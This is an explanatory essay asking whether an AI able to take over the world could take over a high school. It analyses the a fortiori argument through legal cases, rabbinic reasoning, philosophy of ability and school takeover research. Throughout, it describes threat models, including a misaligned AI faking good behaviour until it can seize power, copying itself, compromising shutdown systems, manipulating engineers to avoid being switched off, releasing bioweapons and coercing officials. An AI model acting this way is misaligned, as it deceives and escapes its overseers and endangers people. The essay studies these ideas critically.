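# If an AI could take over the world, could it take over a high school?

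## The argument and how people use it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence gains control over human affairs and people cannot regain it. Researchers, forecasters and sceptics have long argued about whether this could happen, nearly always on a global scale. Asking whether an AI that could take over the world could also take over a high school makes the reasoning easier to inspect. Some people think it obviously could, and expect trouble on a small scale before a large one. Others think an AI would fail to take over a school, and find that reassuring.

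The example is telling because a school is so ordinary. A principal runs it with dozens of teachers and office staff, under a school board or a local authority. Nobody designed it to withstand an intelligent adversary, and it looks easy to take over compared with the armed forces of a nuclear state. But anyone who wanted to run it against the wishes of its hundreds of teenagers and the adults who deal with them would have to get those people to do things day after day. Most of us have spent years in a school and have some feel for how the attempt would go, which nobody has for the conquest of the planet.

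To take over a school, for present purposes, is to decide what it does against the wishes of those entitled to decide, while the rest of the world carries on. (The phrase "take over" has other senses, and some of them change the answer.)

### What people mean by AI takeover

Most discussion of takeover starts from superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. The worry is about a superintelligence that is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not want it to have. The physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that people who forecast extinction devote nearly all their effort to showing that such a system is possible, then cover the actual killing in two or three vague paragraphs.

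*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) summarises the usual argument for why a misaligned AI might want control. If an AI's goals conflict with human interests, it may prefer a world in which it is fully in charge. With today's systems, people can spot bad behaviour and penalise it in training, or shut a faulty model down and update it. A smarter system could see this coming and fake good behaviour until it was in a position to gain power. By the time anyone noticed, it might have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down.

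World takeover means that AI gains control that humanity as a whole can no longer reverse, which separates it from an accident. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that once somebody activates a superintelligence without having solved alignment, nobody will ever regain control over it or change its goals.

An AI could take over the world without killing anyone, but in the best-known stories nearly everybody dies. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), a sceptic, retells one of these stories in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast that a group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and covers the prairies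 and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then, in mid-2030, with humans in the way, it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Little of the story involves getting a reluctant organisation to follow orders.

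### The premises

The reasoning that leads from the world to a school goes like this:

1. This AI could take over the world.
2. Taking over a school is easier than taking over the world.
3. Whoever can do the harder of two things can do the easier.
4. So this AI could take over a school.

This is an a fortiori argument, an inference that what holds in a harder or less likely case holds all the more in an easier or more likely one. We often reason this way, and it usually works. For example, someone who can lift a hundred kilograms can lift fifty. But a chess grandmaster may be unable to settle a crying toddler, which many people who are bad at chess find easy. So the third premise needs conditions, and identifying them is a separate question.

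The second and third premises together imply that if this AI could take over the world, it could take over a school. The forward argument adds the premise that the AI could take over the world and concludes that it could take over a school. The backward argument adds the premise that the AI could not take over a school and concludes that it could not take over the world.

Both arguments are logically valid, and both depend on the premise that if an AI could take over the world, it could take over a high school. An AI that could take over the world but not a school would make that premise false. If such an AI is possible, the forward argument would wrongly conclude that it could take over a school. The backward argument's error would be more dangerous, because someone who watched the AI fail at the school would pronounce it harmless when it could in fact take over the world.

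So nobody can consistently use the third premise to predict small takeovers and then reject it when a sceptic uses it to dismiss large ones. The two camps disagree about which claim to start from. One is more confident that some AI could take over the world, and the other is more confident that it would fail to take over a high school. If the conditional holds, they cannot both be right about the same AI.

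### Three uses

People who reason forward usually want a prediction out of it: small takeovers should become possible first, so trouble in schools or companies would come before trouble on a planetary scale. The premises deliver slightly less than this. They imply that on the day some AI becomes able to take over the world, it is also able to take over a school, so the small feat becomes possible no later than the large one. To get an interval in which AIs could seize schools but not the planet, one has to add that their abilities grow gradually enough to leave a gap. If developers jumped from a system that could do neither to one that could do both, the forward argument would be perfectly sound and nobody would have had a warning. (Whether an AI that could take over a school would bother to is a further question.)

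The backward argument offers reassurance, and it appeals to people because it starts from something they know about. It is easy to believe that an AI would fail if it tried to run a school over the principal's objections, with parents calling the office and the board calling the police. If it would fail there, the reasoning goes, we can stop worrying about it taking over the world.

The argument's conclusion applies only to the AI in its premise. Showing that this year's systems could not take over a school establishes, at best, that this year's systems could not take over the world. Reassurance about later systems would require showing that no AI anyone is going to build could take over a school, a much bigger claim for which current systems' failures are weak evidence. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls that in 2022 critics were pointing to language models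 that could not work out how many trophies were on a table after two were put down and another was added. By October 2026, he writes, an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier-Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. This is not direct evidence about schools, but it suggests that the limits of AI systems tend not to last long.

The remaining use of the argument is to test whether an AI is dangerous by putting it in a school, or a good simulation of one, and seeing whether it can gain control. If the AI tries as hard as it can and fails, the backward argument applies, and it could not take over the world. If it succeeds, nothing follows about whether it could take over the world, because under the third premise whoever can do the harder thing can do the easier one, and nobody believes the converse. Success might still be alarming as evidence of the AI's goals. Even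 the conclusion from failure assumes that the AI really was trying, which is an awkward assumption if the worry is that an AI might hide what it can do.

### MIRI, Hanania and the direction of the step

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns against building superintelligence, makes one of the strongest claims on the forward side of the argument. *The Problem* (2024) defines superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones, and says the expected outcome of building it with anything like current methods is human extinction. It says AI companies are aiming for systems with abilities ranging from theoretical physics to "deftly navigating social environments". A superintelligence would presumably be better than any human at outmanoeuvring a school principal.

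Anyone who accepts this definition barely needs the third premise, because they can reason directly from "all capacities" to the capacities needed to take over a school, without first considering a world takeover. But "surpasses humans" is a comparison, and humans are mostly unable to take over schools, so an AI could be better at it than any human and still fail. Even a brilliant person would not get past the front office if they were a stranger with no job at the school.

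The definition also covers only the most advanced AIs. MIRI expects weaker AIs to show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", and the third premise looks shakiest for AIs like these. An AI that is superb at virology but useless with teenagers might threaten humanity without being able to take over a school.

People disagree about how long such mixtures will last. Pinker (2026) says in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at solving some problems and not others. Alexander answers that abilities tend to rise together. The AIs that translate best also write the best sonnets and political forecasts, often without being trained specifically for those tasks. An AI's ability to do something enormous is fair evidence that it can do a particular smaller thing if Alexander is right, but weak evidence if Pinker is. Even if Alexander is right,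 a tendency for skills to rise together is weaker than the third premise, which allows no exceptions.

Among sceptics, the political writer Richard Hanania comes closest to the school example in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* The title refers to the Chinese Communist Party and to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Hanania says at the outset that he has low confidence and is a novice on AI. He mainly argues that extra intelligence often helps very little, either because a problem is so easy that modest intelligence is enough or because it is so hard that no amount would solve it. He suggests that no intellect could get Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs.

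He thinks politics is mostly hard in this way, and that it gets harder as the number of people grows. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a school of a thousand has about half a million and a world of eight billion has about 3.2 × 10¹⁹. A chess program can practise in simulation because a simulated game is the same as a real one. An AI cannot practise politics this way, because it would need some of the control it was trying to win just to check its model of the world.

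Hanania then considers an AI with no master plan, which outsmarts whoever it is dealing with at the time. It manipulates people enough to avoid being switched off, gains control of the company that made it, and expands from there as chances arise. He replies that each step is harder than the last. An AI that can manipulate a few engineers might not be able to take over a state, and even one that can take over a state might not be able to take over the world. Delay also hurts the AI, because people get time to adjust and other AIs appear, some of which people may have built to stop it.

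Hanania's objection is sensible, and it weakens the inference from a successful small takeover to a coming large one, which people would be tempted to draw if an AI ever passed the school test. But the forward argument goes from large to small, so someone can agree with everything Hanania says about engineers and states and still hold that an AI able to take over the world could take over a school. In fact, if each stage really is harder than the one before, that supports the second premise.

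Hanania's readers raised a different objection, and in a follow-up he accepted that he was wrong to imagine an AI working its way up through normal politics, because killing people is easier than controlling them. One reader suggested an engineered virus that lies dormant until it has infected everyone. Another pointed out that a president who presses the nuclear button doesn't need to model the millions of people he is about to kill. Hanania had thought that focusing on the complexity of society was a useful way to approach the problem, but he agreed that it now seemed the wrong one.

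The concession also matters for the high school question. If an AI could take over the world only by winning over companies and governments one after another, then failing at a high school would be a bad sign for its prospects, and the backward argument would carry weight. But an AI that could take over with a virus wouldn't need to win over teachers, so failing at a high school would be weaker evidence that it couldn't take over the world.

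## When the greater includes the lesser

Philosophers, rabbis and judges have reasoned for over two thousand years that whoever can do the harder of two things can also do the easier one. Their disputes are a good guide to where this reasoning fails.

### Fathers, neighbours and a goring ox

One of the earliest surviving accounts of the a fortiori argument is in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, his handbook on persuasion, collected in *The Complete Aristotle*. The *Rhetoric* includes it in a list of lines of proof and gives examples. If even the gods do not know everything, then human beings certainly don't. Likewise, a man who hits his father also hits his neighbours. The principle is that whenever the less likely of two things holds, so does the likelier one.

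Both examples are persuasive, but the principle isn't strictly true. A man might hit his father after a long private quarrel and never touch a neighbour. Even if hitting neighbours is far more common than hitting fathers, that doesn't mean everyone who hits his father also hits his neighbours.

The same gap exists with AI. Suppose there were a hundred possible AI designs, of which forty could take over a school and five could take over the world. A design picked at random would be more likely to be able to take over a school than the world. But the five that could take over the world might all be unable to take over a school. The forward argument depends on a claim about each AI, which doesn't follow from a claim about what AIs in general are likely to manage.

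Jewish law has its own version, the kal vachomer, literally "lenient and strict". As My Jewish Learning's *Bava Kamma 25* explains it, if a serious matter gets some lenient treatment, a less serious matter gets it too, and if a less serious matter carries some restriction, so does a more serious one. The example is from Exodus, where Moses objects that if the lowly Israelites won't listen to him, Pharaoh surely won't. (Three verses earlier, Exodus puts the Israelites' failure to listen down to broken spirits and hard labour. Pharaoh had neither problem, so Moses may have been comparing them on the wrong thing.)

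The rabbis also limited how much such an argument can prove. They disagreed about an ox that gores in the injured party's own yard, a case the Torah does not cover, according to *Bava Kamma 25a-b* (2016). An owner whose ox gores in a public place pays half the damage. An owner whose ox grazes or tramples pays nothing in a public place but pays in full in a private yard. Rabbi Tarfon reasoned that because the law treats goring more severely than grazing or trampling in public, the owner must also pay in full for goring in the yard. The other sages set the payment at half, under the rule of dayo ("it is enough"), by which the new case can inherit only what held in the old one.

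*Arguing a fortiori* (Duarte d'Almeida, 2017) describes an English widow's lawyer who ran into the same limit in 1983. The lawyer claimed that the widow would have received £350,000 if her marriage had ended in divorce, so, a fortiori, she should get £450,000 because it had ended in her husband's death. The judge would not accept that she must be entitled to more. Duarte d'Almeida thinks she may have had a good argument for £350,000, but she needed a separate reason for the extra £100,000.

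This limit applies to the forward argument even if the rest of it works. The argument would show that an AI able to take over the world could take over a school, but not that it could do so easily, quickly or without anybody noticing. The idea that a superintelligence would be running the school within hours is a further assumption.

### The missing scale

Duarte d'Almeida, a legal philosopher, builds his analysis on an everyday remark: "He does not touch cider; he will certainly refuse whisky." Written out, the reasoning is:

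1. There is some strength of alcohol at which this man starts refusing drinks.
2. Cider reaches that strength.
3. Whisky is stronger than cider.
4. So whisky reaches it too, and he will refuse whisky.

This argument is valid, but the speaker left nearly all of it unstated. If the man refuses cider because he dislikes apples, he may still happily drink whisky.

The inference also runs downwards, from a thing that falls short of some threshold to anything lower on the same scale. That is the form the forward argument takes:

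1. There is some level of difficulty below which this AI can do every task.
2. Taking over the world falls below that level.
3. Taking over a school is less difficult than taking over the world.
4. So taking over a school falls below it too, and the AI can do it.

Duarte d'Almeida points out that people use arguments like this because they can draw a conclusion without knowing where the threshold is, or exactly where the new case falls on the scale. You can be sure about the whisky without knowing its strength. This is useful for reasoning about AI, because nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to take over either a school or the world. But the argument depends on a single scale of difficulty determining what this AI can do, and on both tasks falling on that scale in the order we assume.

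People get that order wrong even when they have the facts. Duarte d'Almeida analyses a British insurance case about whether drums of gasoline added substantially to the risk of insuring a wooden ship. Much of the evidence suggested that any objection to carrying gasoline on a steel ship applied even more strongly to a wooden one. An appeal judge disagreed, because this wooden ship also carried its own fuel oil and 600 tons of barrel staves, and a serious fire would have destroyed it before the flames got anywhere near the drums. A steel ship without gasoline might have survived a fire. So gasoline added less risk to the wooden ship, even though the wooden ship was more likely to burn.

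Let *x* ≤ *y* mean that task *x* is no harder than task *y*. The inference is safe for a given AI if, whenever it can do *y* and *x* ≤ *y*, it can also do *x*. Logicians would call the set of tasks it can do downward closed. The backward argument relies on the same condition, which implies that whenever the AI cannot do *x* and *x* ≤ *y*, it cannot do *y*.

The premise that whoever can do the harder thing can do the easier is true by definition if "*x* is no harder than *y*" means that everyone who can do *y* can do *x*. But then it is no longer obvious that a school is easier to take over than the world, because this now means that every possible AI able to take over the world could take over a school, which is the point in dispute. If "easier" keeps its everyday meaning, a school is obviously easier to take over because it is small and has no army, but the general premise is in doubt. I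 suspect that much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between these two meanings.

A task can look like the lesser of two for three different reasons.

The most secure reason to infer that someone who can do a greater task can also do a lesser one is that the lesser task is part of the greater. Carrying a full crate of bottles upstairs, for example, includes carrying each bottle in it. Duarte d'Almeida discusses an English court which reasoned that because some men owned certain property, they had, a fortiori, the lesser rights needed to leave it in another's care. He agrees with the conclusion but denies that the argument is a fortiori, since ownership is a bundle of rights that includes those lesser ones. Taking over the world would likewise include taking over a high school if it consisted of taking over every institution one by one, but an AI could put itself beyond humanity's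 power to remove without ever deciding what happens at a particular school.

The lesser task may rank lower on a common scale, a single ordering of tasks by difficulty that holds for every agent being compared. Weights form such a scale, because anyone who can lift a heavier one can lift a lighter one. Where such a scale exists, we can also infer that an agent capable of the greater task is capable of the lesser. Whether one scale covers taking over both schools and worlds is a large, separate question.

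The lesser task may instead just be smaller. A school has fewer people than the world, less money and no missiles. That makes it easier for an AI to take over only if smaller tasks are easier, and often they aren't. A demolition crew that can flatten a tower block may be unable to remove one flat on the sixth floor without destroying the flats around it.

### Casinos, liquor and the word "greater"

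American judges have argued over this for decades under the name "the greater includes the lesser". Puerto Rico had legalised casinos in the hope that tourists would gamble in them, but it barred the casinos from advertising to its own residents. In *Posadas de Puerto Rico Assoc. v. Tourism Co* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the restriction by five votes to four. The majority first applied the usual test for limits on commercial speech. It then reasoned that a government with the greater power to ban casino gambling must also have the lesser power to ban advertisements for it. According to Berman's *Commercial Speech and the Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine*, this second argument seems to have been an alternative ground for the ruling.

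Ten years later, Rhode Island used the same argument to defend its ban on stores advertising liquor prices. The state claimed that because it could ban alcohol outright, it could also ban the advertising. In *44 Liquormart, Inc. v. Rhode Island* (1996), all nine justices voted to strike the law down, though only four joined the part of the opinion that rejected this argument.

Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote that part, did not dispute that greater powers include lesser ones, but he objected that nobody had shown that the power to ban a product is greater than the power to ban speech about it. He suggested that a town that bans bicycle lessons may restrict freedom far more than one that bans riding bicycles within its limits. In *Greater New Orleans Broadcasting Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1999), eight justices agreed that power over conduct does not necessarily include power over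 speech about it.

In February 2026, the Court rejected the argument again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about whether an emergency-powers law let the president impose tariffs. The government had argued that the power to prohibit imports entirely included the lesser power to tax them, according to *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

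Stevens accepted the inference from greater to lesser but disputed which was the greater. A sceptic can make the same reply about schools. They can grant that whoever can do the harder thing can do the easier one, but ask who established that taking over a school is easier than taking over the world.

But these cases can teach us only so much about AI, because they concern what governments *may* do. Lawmakers can permit something drastic while forbidding something mild. The European Court of Human Rights noted in 1980, in a passage that Duarte d'Almeida quotes, that in human rights "he who can do more cannot necessarily do less". At the time, the European Convention allowed the death penalty under certain conditions but prohibited even a brief unlawful detention. Nobody assigns abilities this way, so we need an example in which someone is able to do the greater thing but not the lesser.

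### Drawing a red card

The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave an example in 1975. Given a pack of cards, he can pick out on request a card that is either red or black, since every card is one or the other. But he can't pick out a red card on request, or a black one. *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges* (Mandelkern, 2024) also reproduces Kenny's version with darts. A player might be quite sure of hitting the board but not at all sure of hitting the top half, or the bottom half, when told to.

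Kenny was attacking the idea that being able to do something is just a kind of possibility. Writing ◇ for "it is possible that", standard logics of possibility include the principle

◇(*A* or *B*) → (◇*A* or ◇*B*).

If it is possible that a card is red or black, then it is possible that it is red or possible that it is black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is a problem for the view that being able to do something means doing it in at least one possible situation that meets some condition. Suppose Kenny is able to draw a red or black card, but is neither able to draw a red one nor able to draw a black one. On this view, there is a suitable situation in which he draws a card that is red or black. Since the card in that situation must be one or the other, the view implies that he is able to draw a red card or able to draw a black one, which contradicts the assumption.

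The logician Mark Brown proposed a repair that uses sets of situations instead of single ones. Roughly, you can bring something about if some action open to you leads to it however things turn out. Drawing from the pack will always give Kenny a card that is red or black, but not always a red one. On this account, an agent can be very reliable at getting one of several results without being able to choose which.

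A world takeover is an "or" on an enormous scale. The AI might use a virus, or blackmail, or a slow purchase of the world's industry, and it might start in any country in any year. Suppose it had ten independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working. Its chance of succeeding by at least one of them would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, although it would probably fail at any route you cared to name. (This is generous to the AI. It assumes that the AI survives each failure, and that people who foil the first nine attempts learn nothing useful for the tenth.)

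The target of a school takeover is a specific school. The AI may still choose among methods, but each has to work on the same few buildings and the same principal. If she is stubborn, taking over an easier school instead wouldn't count.

"Could it take over a high school?" might mean a high school the AI chooses, or one that we pick. The first is easier, because the AI could look for a school with a gullible principal and a chaotic office. A sceptic who pictures the school they attended and asks how an AI would ever take it over is asking about the second. People arguing about this should say which they mean, because an AI could well manage the first and not the second.

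Kenny's example shows that the inference can fail, but not that it fails here. He draws blind, whereas a capable AI would watch what happens and change its plans, and an agent good enough at that might also be able to hit specific targets. Reliable ability also matters less when the subject is danger, because an AI that could conquer the world only by a fluke would still be dangerous.

### Taking the school along with the world

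Someone defending the forward argument has a good reply to all of this, which is that the school is part of the world. An AI that can take over the world can take over the school along with it. Once it controls the money, the police and the electricity, it can tell the principal what to do. This looks like an attempt to put the argument in its most defensible form.

This reply works only if the AI is allowed to use any means, including conquering the rest of the world. A school takeover, as defined here, leaves the rest of the world as it was, so conquering the planet to run one school doesn't count. That might seem like a technicality, so suppose we drop that condition. The reply then works as long as there is still a school. If the AI killed everyone, scattered the families or ended schooling, there would be no school left to run.

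A footnote in *44 Liquormart* contains a close legal parallel. In an earlier case, the justices had assumed that a city could ban all newspaper racks from its pavements, yet they held that it could not ban only the racks that contained certain commercial publications. Physically, a city could likewise be able to remove all the racks but not only some of them, depending on its method. A crew that can lift every rack one at a time can lift only the commercial ones, but a city that could remove racks only by flooding the pavements could not spare the others.

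Even where the defence succeeds, it weakens the conclusion people wanted from the argument. In another of Kenny's examples, an applicant for a job in a German department is asked whether he speaks German. He can't properly say yes just because he could speak it after three years of courses. Being able to acquire an ability is different from having it. An AI that could run the school only after conquering the world is in the same position.

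People who reason forward no longer have grounds to predict early trouble. If an AI would take over the school only after taking over the world, there would be no small takeover to warn people of the large one.

Some people reason backward, concluding that an AI could not take over the world because it could not take over a school. This argument is circular if the AI can use any means and taking over the world would leave a school to run. One way to take over the school would then be to take over the world first, so nobody could be confident that the AI could not take over the school without already being confident that it could not take over the world.

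### What a true counterexample needs

A counterexample needs a single AI that would succeed in taking over the world but fail to take over a high school on the same date, with the same resources and permitted means. Most examples that come to mind break at least one of these conditions.

In a passage that Mandelkern quotes, the philosopher David Lewis says that he can speak Finnish and an ape can't, if we consider only the larynx and nervous system. But he couldn't work as an interpreter in Helsinki, because he has never learned Finnish. What someone can do depends on which facts we hold fixed, and we can switch between sets of facts without noticing.

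People usually imagine an AI having more resources when it takes over the world than when it takes over a school. In the first case, it has years of preparation, thousands of copies of itself and perhaps a laboratory, and it may be free to kill. In the second, it is a chatbot sending emails to the principal, and it may be limited to persuasion. This makes the school look harder to take over, but the comparison shows only that an AI with more time, money and weapons can do more than an AI with less.

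The two takeovers can be attempted under the same conditions and still require different results, though. Taking over a school includes having it still running at the end, so an AI that can't manage that has failed a fair test.

A single success or failure also doesn't always show whether someone has an ability. Kenny's hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in his life without having the ability to hit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt but presumably had the ability to make it. So one failed attempt on a school would not show that an AI was unable to take over schools, and one success might only be luck. Kenny allows that a single performance can be enough if the task is too difficult to do by luck, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. A world takeover is probably that difficult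 too, so one success would show the ability.

An AI that is superb at virology but useless with teenagers comes close to being a counterexample. Given the same week, laboratory and freedom to kill for both tasks, it could release a pathogen that leaves nobody alive to resist it. But it couldn't take over a school this way, because no teachers or students would be left, and it has no other method that works. It is a true counterexample only if killing everyone counts as taking over the world.

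## What is taken over, and by whom

People use "take over" to mean very different things, and whether killing everyone counts as taking over the world depends on which meaning is used. Someone might say that hackers took over a school when they locked its computers, or that a state took one over when it dismissed the board. An AI might be able to do one but not the other. "The AI" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a single running program or every AI system on Earth.

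### Five degrees of control over a school

A typical US public high school belongs to a district with an elected board. The board approves budgets and tax rates, sets policy on everything from safety to instruction, and hires a superintendent to manage daily operations, as Dey (2026) explains in *Texas public school takeovers*. Each school's principal answers to the superintendent. All of them work under state law, but Schueler and Bleiberg (2022) say in *Evaluating Education Governance* that local boards have the primary authority for running schools.

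An outsider could gain control over such a school to five different degrees:

1. Breaking into its systems, for example to read staff email or pupils' files.
2. Stopping it from working, for a morning or for good.
3. Secretly steering its decisions, for example by feeding the principal doctored figures.
4. Holding recognised authority, so that the law and the staff accept its right to give orders.
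5. Getting staff and pupils to do what it wants.

These are listed roughly from easiest to hardest, but an AI wouldn't have to go through them in order. A pupil who phones in a bomb threat can empty the building without breaking into anything. Half the staff may ignore a principal who has full authority, while a well-liked football coach gets his way with no authority over anybody's timetable.

An AI that only broke in, or only closed the school, would not have taken it over in the sense used here, because it would not be deciding what the school does. An AI that secretly steered the school would have taken it over if it controlled most of the decisions that matter, since the board would object if it knew. If the board freely gave an AI the principal's job, there would be no takeover, because the AI would be entitled to decide. Holding the job would count only if the AI got it by fraud or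 threats, or kept it after the board wanted it back. Even then, the AI would decide nothing if nobody followed its orders, so the clearest case of a takeover is an AI getting people to do what it wants. This is also what most of us picture when we doubt that an AI could take over a school.

### A teenager with a stolen login

In late 2024, a Massachusetts college student named Matthew Lane used stolen login details to get into the network of a company that stores data for school systems in the United States, Canada and elsewhere. He copied the data to a server he had leased in Ukraine. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts (*Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions*, 2025), the company then received a threat to leak the records of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers unless it paid about $2.85 million in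 Bitcoin. The records included Social Security numbers, home addresses and medical information.

The company was PowerSchool, and Lane was 19, according to Smalley's *PowerSchool hacker sentenced to 4 years in prison*. PowerSchool paid the ransom. Prosecutors called the incident the largest known breach of American schoolchildren's data, according to SC Media's *PowerSchool hacker jailed for four years*. In October 2025 a judge sentenced Lane to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution.

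Lane broke into systems on a scale that few criminals reach, but this did not give him control of any school or any say over what it taught or whom it hired.

In Lane's crime, too, the bigger task was the easier one. He could reach the records of tens of millions of pupils with one login because one company held them all. That login would have been useless for stealing the files of a particular high school with 1,000 pupils if the school kept them on paper or with another company. The number of people affected by a break-in is a poor guide to how hard it is.

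### When the state takes over

State officials who take over a school district have nearly the opposite problem from Lane's. They get recognised authority immediately, but then have to achieve something with it.

In Texas, the education commissioner can remove a district's elected trustees and appoint a board of managers to take over all their duties. If a single school receives five consecutive failing grades, the commissioner must either close the school or replace the district's leaders. Dey reports that he has replaced them in seven districts since 2023, including Houston and Fort Worth. According to Ballotpedia's *State takeovers of K-12 public school districts*, 35 states had laws allowing takeovers of districts or schools as of 2025. In *Do state takeovers of school districts work?*, Schueler, Lyon and Bleiberg (2023) counted 139 takeovers over three decades. States cited money problems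 in 68% of them and poor academic performance in 46%, often giving more than one reason.

These cases show how much control over a school comes with the authority to run it. They differ from an AI takeover because the law entitles the state to overrule the trustees.

Schueler and Bleiberg looked at what takeovers did to pupils' test results. They studied the 35 that took place between 2011 and 2016, which CommonWealth Beacon says were spread over 14 states. States set different tests, so the researchers used a Stanford archive that puts the results on a scale on which districts in different states can be compared. Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of a takeover as

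(change in districts taken over) − (change in comparison districts over the same period).

If scores rose by three points in the districts taken over and by five in the comparison districts, the estimated effect would be minus two points. The method assumes that without a takeover, scores would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That could be wrong, because states choose districts that are already in trouble, and those districts might have kept declining or might have recovered anyway. *A Shock to the System* (2019), an early version of the project, describes some of the precautions. The researchers adjusted for many district characteristics and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year, and they checked whether the results held in different samples.

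Chalkbeat's *Struggling schools don’t get a boost from state takeovers, study shows* describes a study that found no evidence that takeovers helped on average. English scores dipped in the first few years, but the effect was gone by the fourth, and there was no clear effect in maths at any point. Results varied a lot by district. Scores improved in Camden, New Jersey, and Lawrence, Massachusetts, but got worse in East St. Louis, Illinois, and Chester Upland, Pennsylvania. Takeovers did the most harm in districts that had been doing comparatively well, and they tended to do more harm in majority-Black districts than in majority-Latino ones.

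Schueler later studied 45 takeovers from 2010 to 2018 and again found no long-run improvement, though Chalkbeat notes that Houston's scores have risen since the state took over there.

Test scores are a poor measure of obedience, because the teachers may have done exactly what the state told them and the state may have told them the wrong things. Many of the new managers may also have changed very little. Chalkbeat reports that class sizes and the number of charter schools generally stayed about the same. The results do show that someone can get full legal control of a school without getting the outcome they wanted from its classrooms. An AI that only wanted the pupils in class on time would have an easier task than a state that wants them to read better.

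Takeovers reliably change staffing and spending. The Texas commissioner removed Fort Worth's superintendent, although parents credited her new lesson plans with academic gains. In a study of 104 takeovers between 1990 and 2019, Schueler (2025) and her co-authors found that takeovers raised annual spending by roughly $2,000 per pupil, but most of the increase went to employee benefits and old debts.

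The managers can also struggle to make changes. When Chalkbeat reported on the study of test scores, the superintendent Rhode Island had chosen to turn around Providence's schools had just resigned. The state had also made little visible progress on a new teachers' contract, one of its main aims.

Whoever grants authority can usually take it back. In November 2026, Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned against school district takeovers. She said she would start returning districts to local control as soon as she took office on January 19 (Radcliffe, 2026, *Gina Hinojosa signals plan to roll back Texas school takeovers as governor*). The education commissioner she was choosing would be able to replace any or all of the appointed managers (Menchaca, 2026, *Managers in Texas takeover school districts brace for removal*). The managers had done nothing new to put their positions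 at risk, and most of the people who voted for Hinojosa had probably never set foot in one of their schools.

An AI that became the principal of one school could lose the job because of an election it had no part in. If it controlled the state's education agency instead, it could use the agency's power over districts to put people it chose in charge of a school, at least where the law allowed a takeover. Recognised authority is arranged so that higher offices include many lower ones, but obedience in a classroom doesn't come with a higher office in the same way.

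### What it means to take over the world

"Taking over the world" can mean at least as many things. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. An AI could be in that position for years without acting on it, so the phrase is close to the meaning of "*could* take over the world" in the forward argument.

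Other people mostly have human extinction in mind. Either extinction or takeover can happen without the other, but they are easy to treat as one event because in the *AI 2027* story the AI gains the advantage first and then kills nearly everyone. An AI with an engineered virus might be able to kill everyone without being able to dominate anyone. If the power stations then failed and the AI stopped running, it would not have taken over anything.

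A newer account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that humans could gradually and permanently lose control even if AI improves slowly and no AI ever tries to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to do the work. A state that relies on taxes from its citizens' wages has to keep those citizens reasonably healthy and cooperative, whatever its rulers would prefer.

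If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't. A state that gets its revenue from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think, and companies grown rich on AI can use their money to shape the rules. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because people normally use political power to protect their economic power, and vice versa. Kulveit and colleagues think humans might stay quite wealthy for a time while losing influence, or end up unable to afford land and energy. They say the process could plausibly end in extinction.

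One weakness of these scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues, is that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who can see the change happening might interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might fail to do so, because the pressures reinforce each other and nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping them.

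### Where the inference holds

The inference from world to school is safest for an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. Such an AI could take over a high school without first taking over the world. It could privately tell a state governor what it wanted done at the school and demonstrate what would happen if she refused. This would probably give it all five degrees of control, including the obedience of the staff, though I am less sure that the students would obey.

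But the inference is safe here largely because Bostrom's definition is so demanding. An AI that could destroy cities but couldn't get people to do things could not achieve *complete* domination, so it would not have a decisive strategic advantage. A sceptic can therefore accept that an AI with such an advantage could run a school, and still ask why anyone expects an AI to get one. Showing that an AI could kill a great many people would not be enough to justify that expectation.

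If the AI's feat is human extinction, much less follows about whether it could take over a school. An AI that could kill eight billion people could surely stop a school from working, since even a burst pipe can do that. It could probably also break into the school's systems, given what Lane managed at 19, although an AI specialised in virology might be bad at it. But being able to kill everyone in a building is hardly any evidence of being able to steer the principal, hold her job or get a class to sit down.

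An AI could sometimes turn its ability to destroy into control by threatening to release the virus unless people ran the school its way. But they would have to believe both the threat and that the AI would hold off if they complied, and even then they might refuse. In 1975, the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads and still could not decide who governed Saigon.

The backward argument is weakest here, because an AI that could kill people with a virus wouldn't need anyone's support. If it failed hopelessly to take over a school, that would be some evidence about whether it could govern the world, but very little about whether it could kill everyone.

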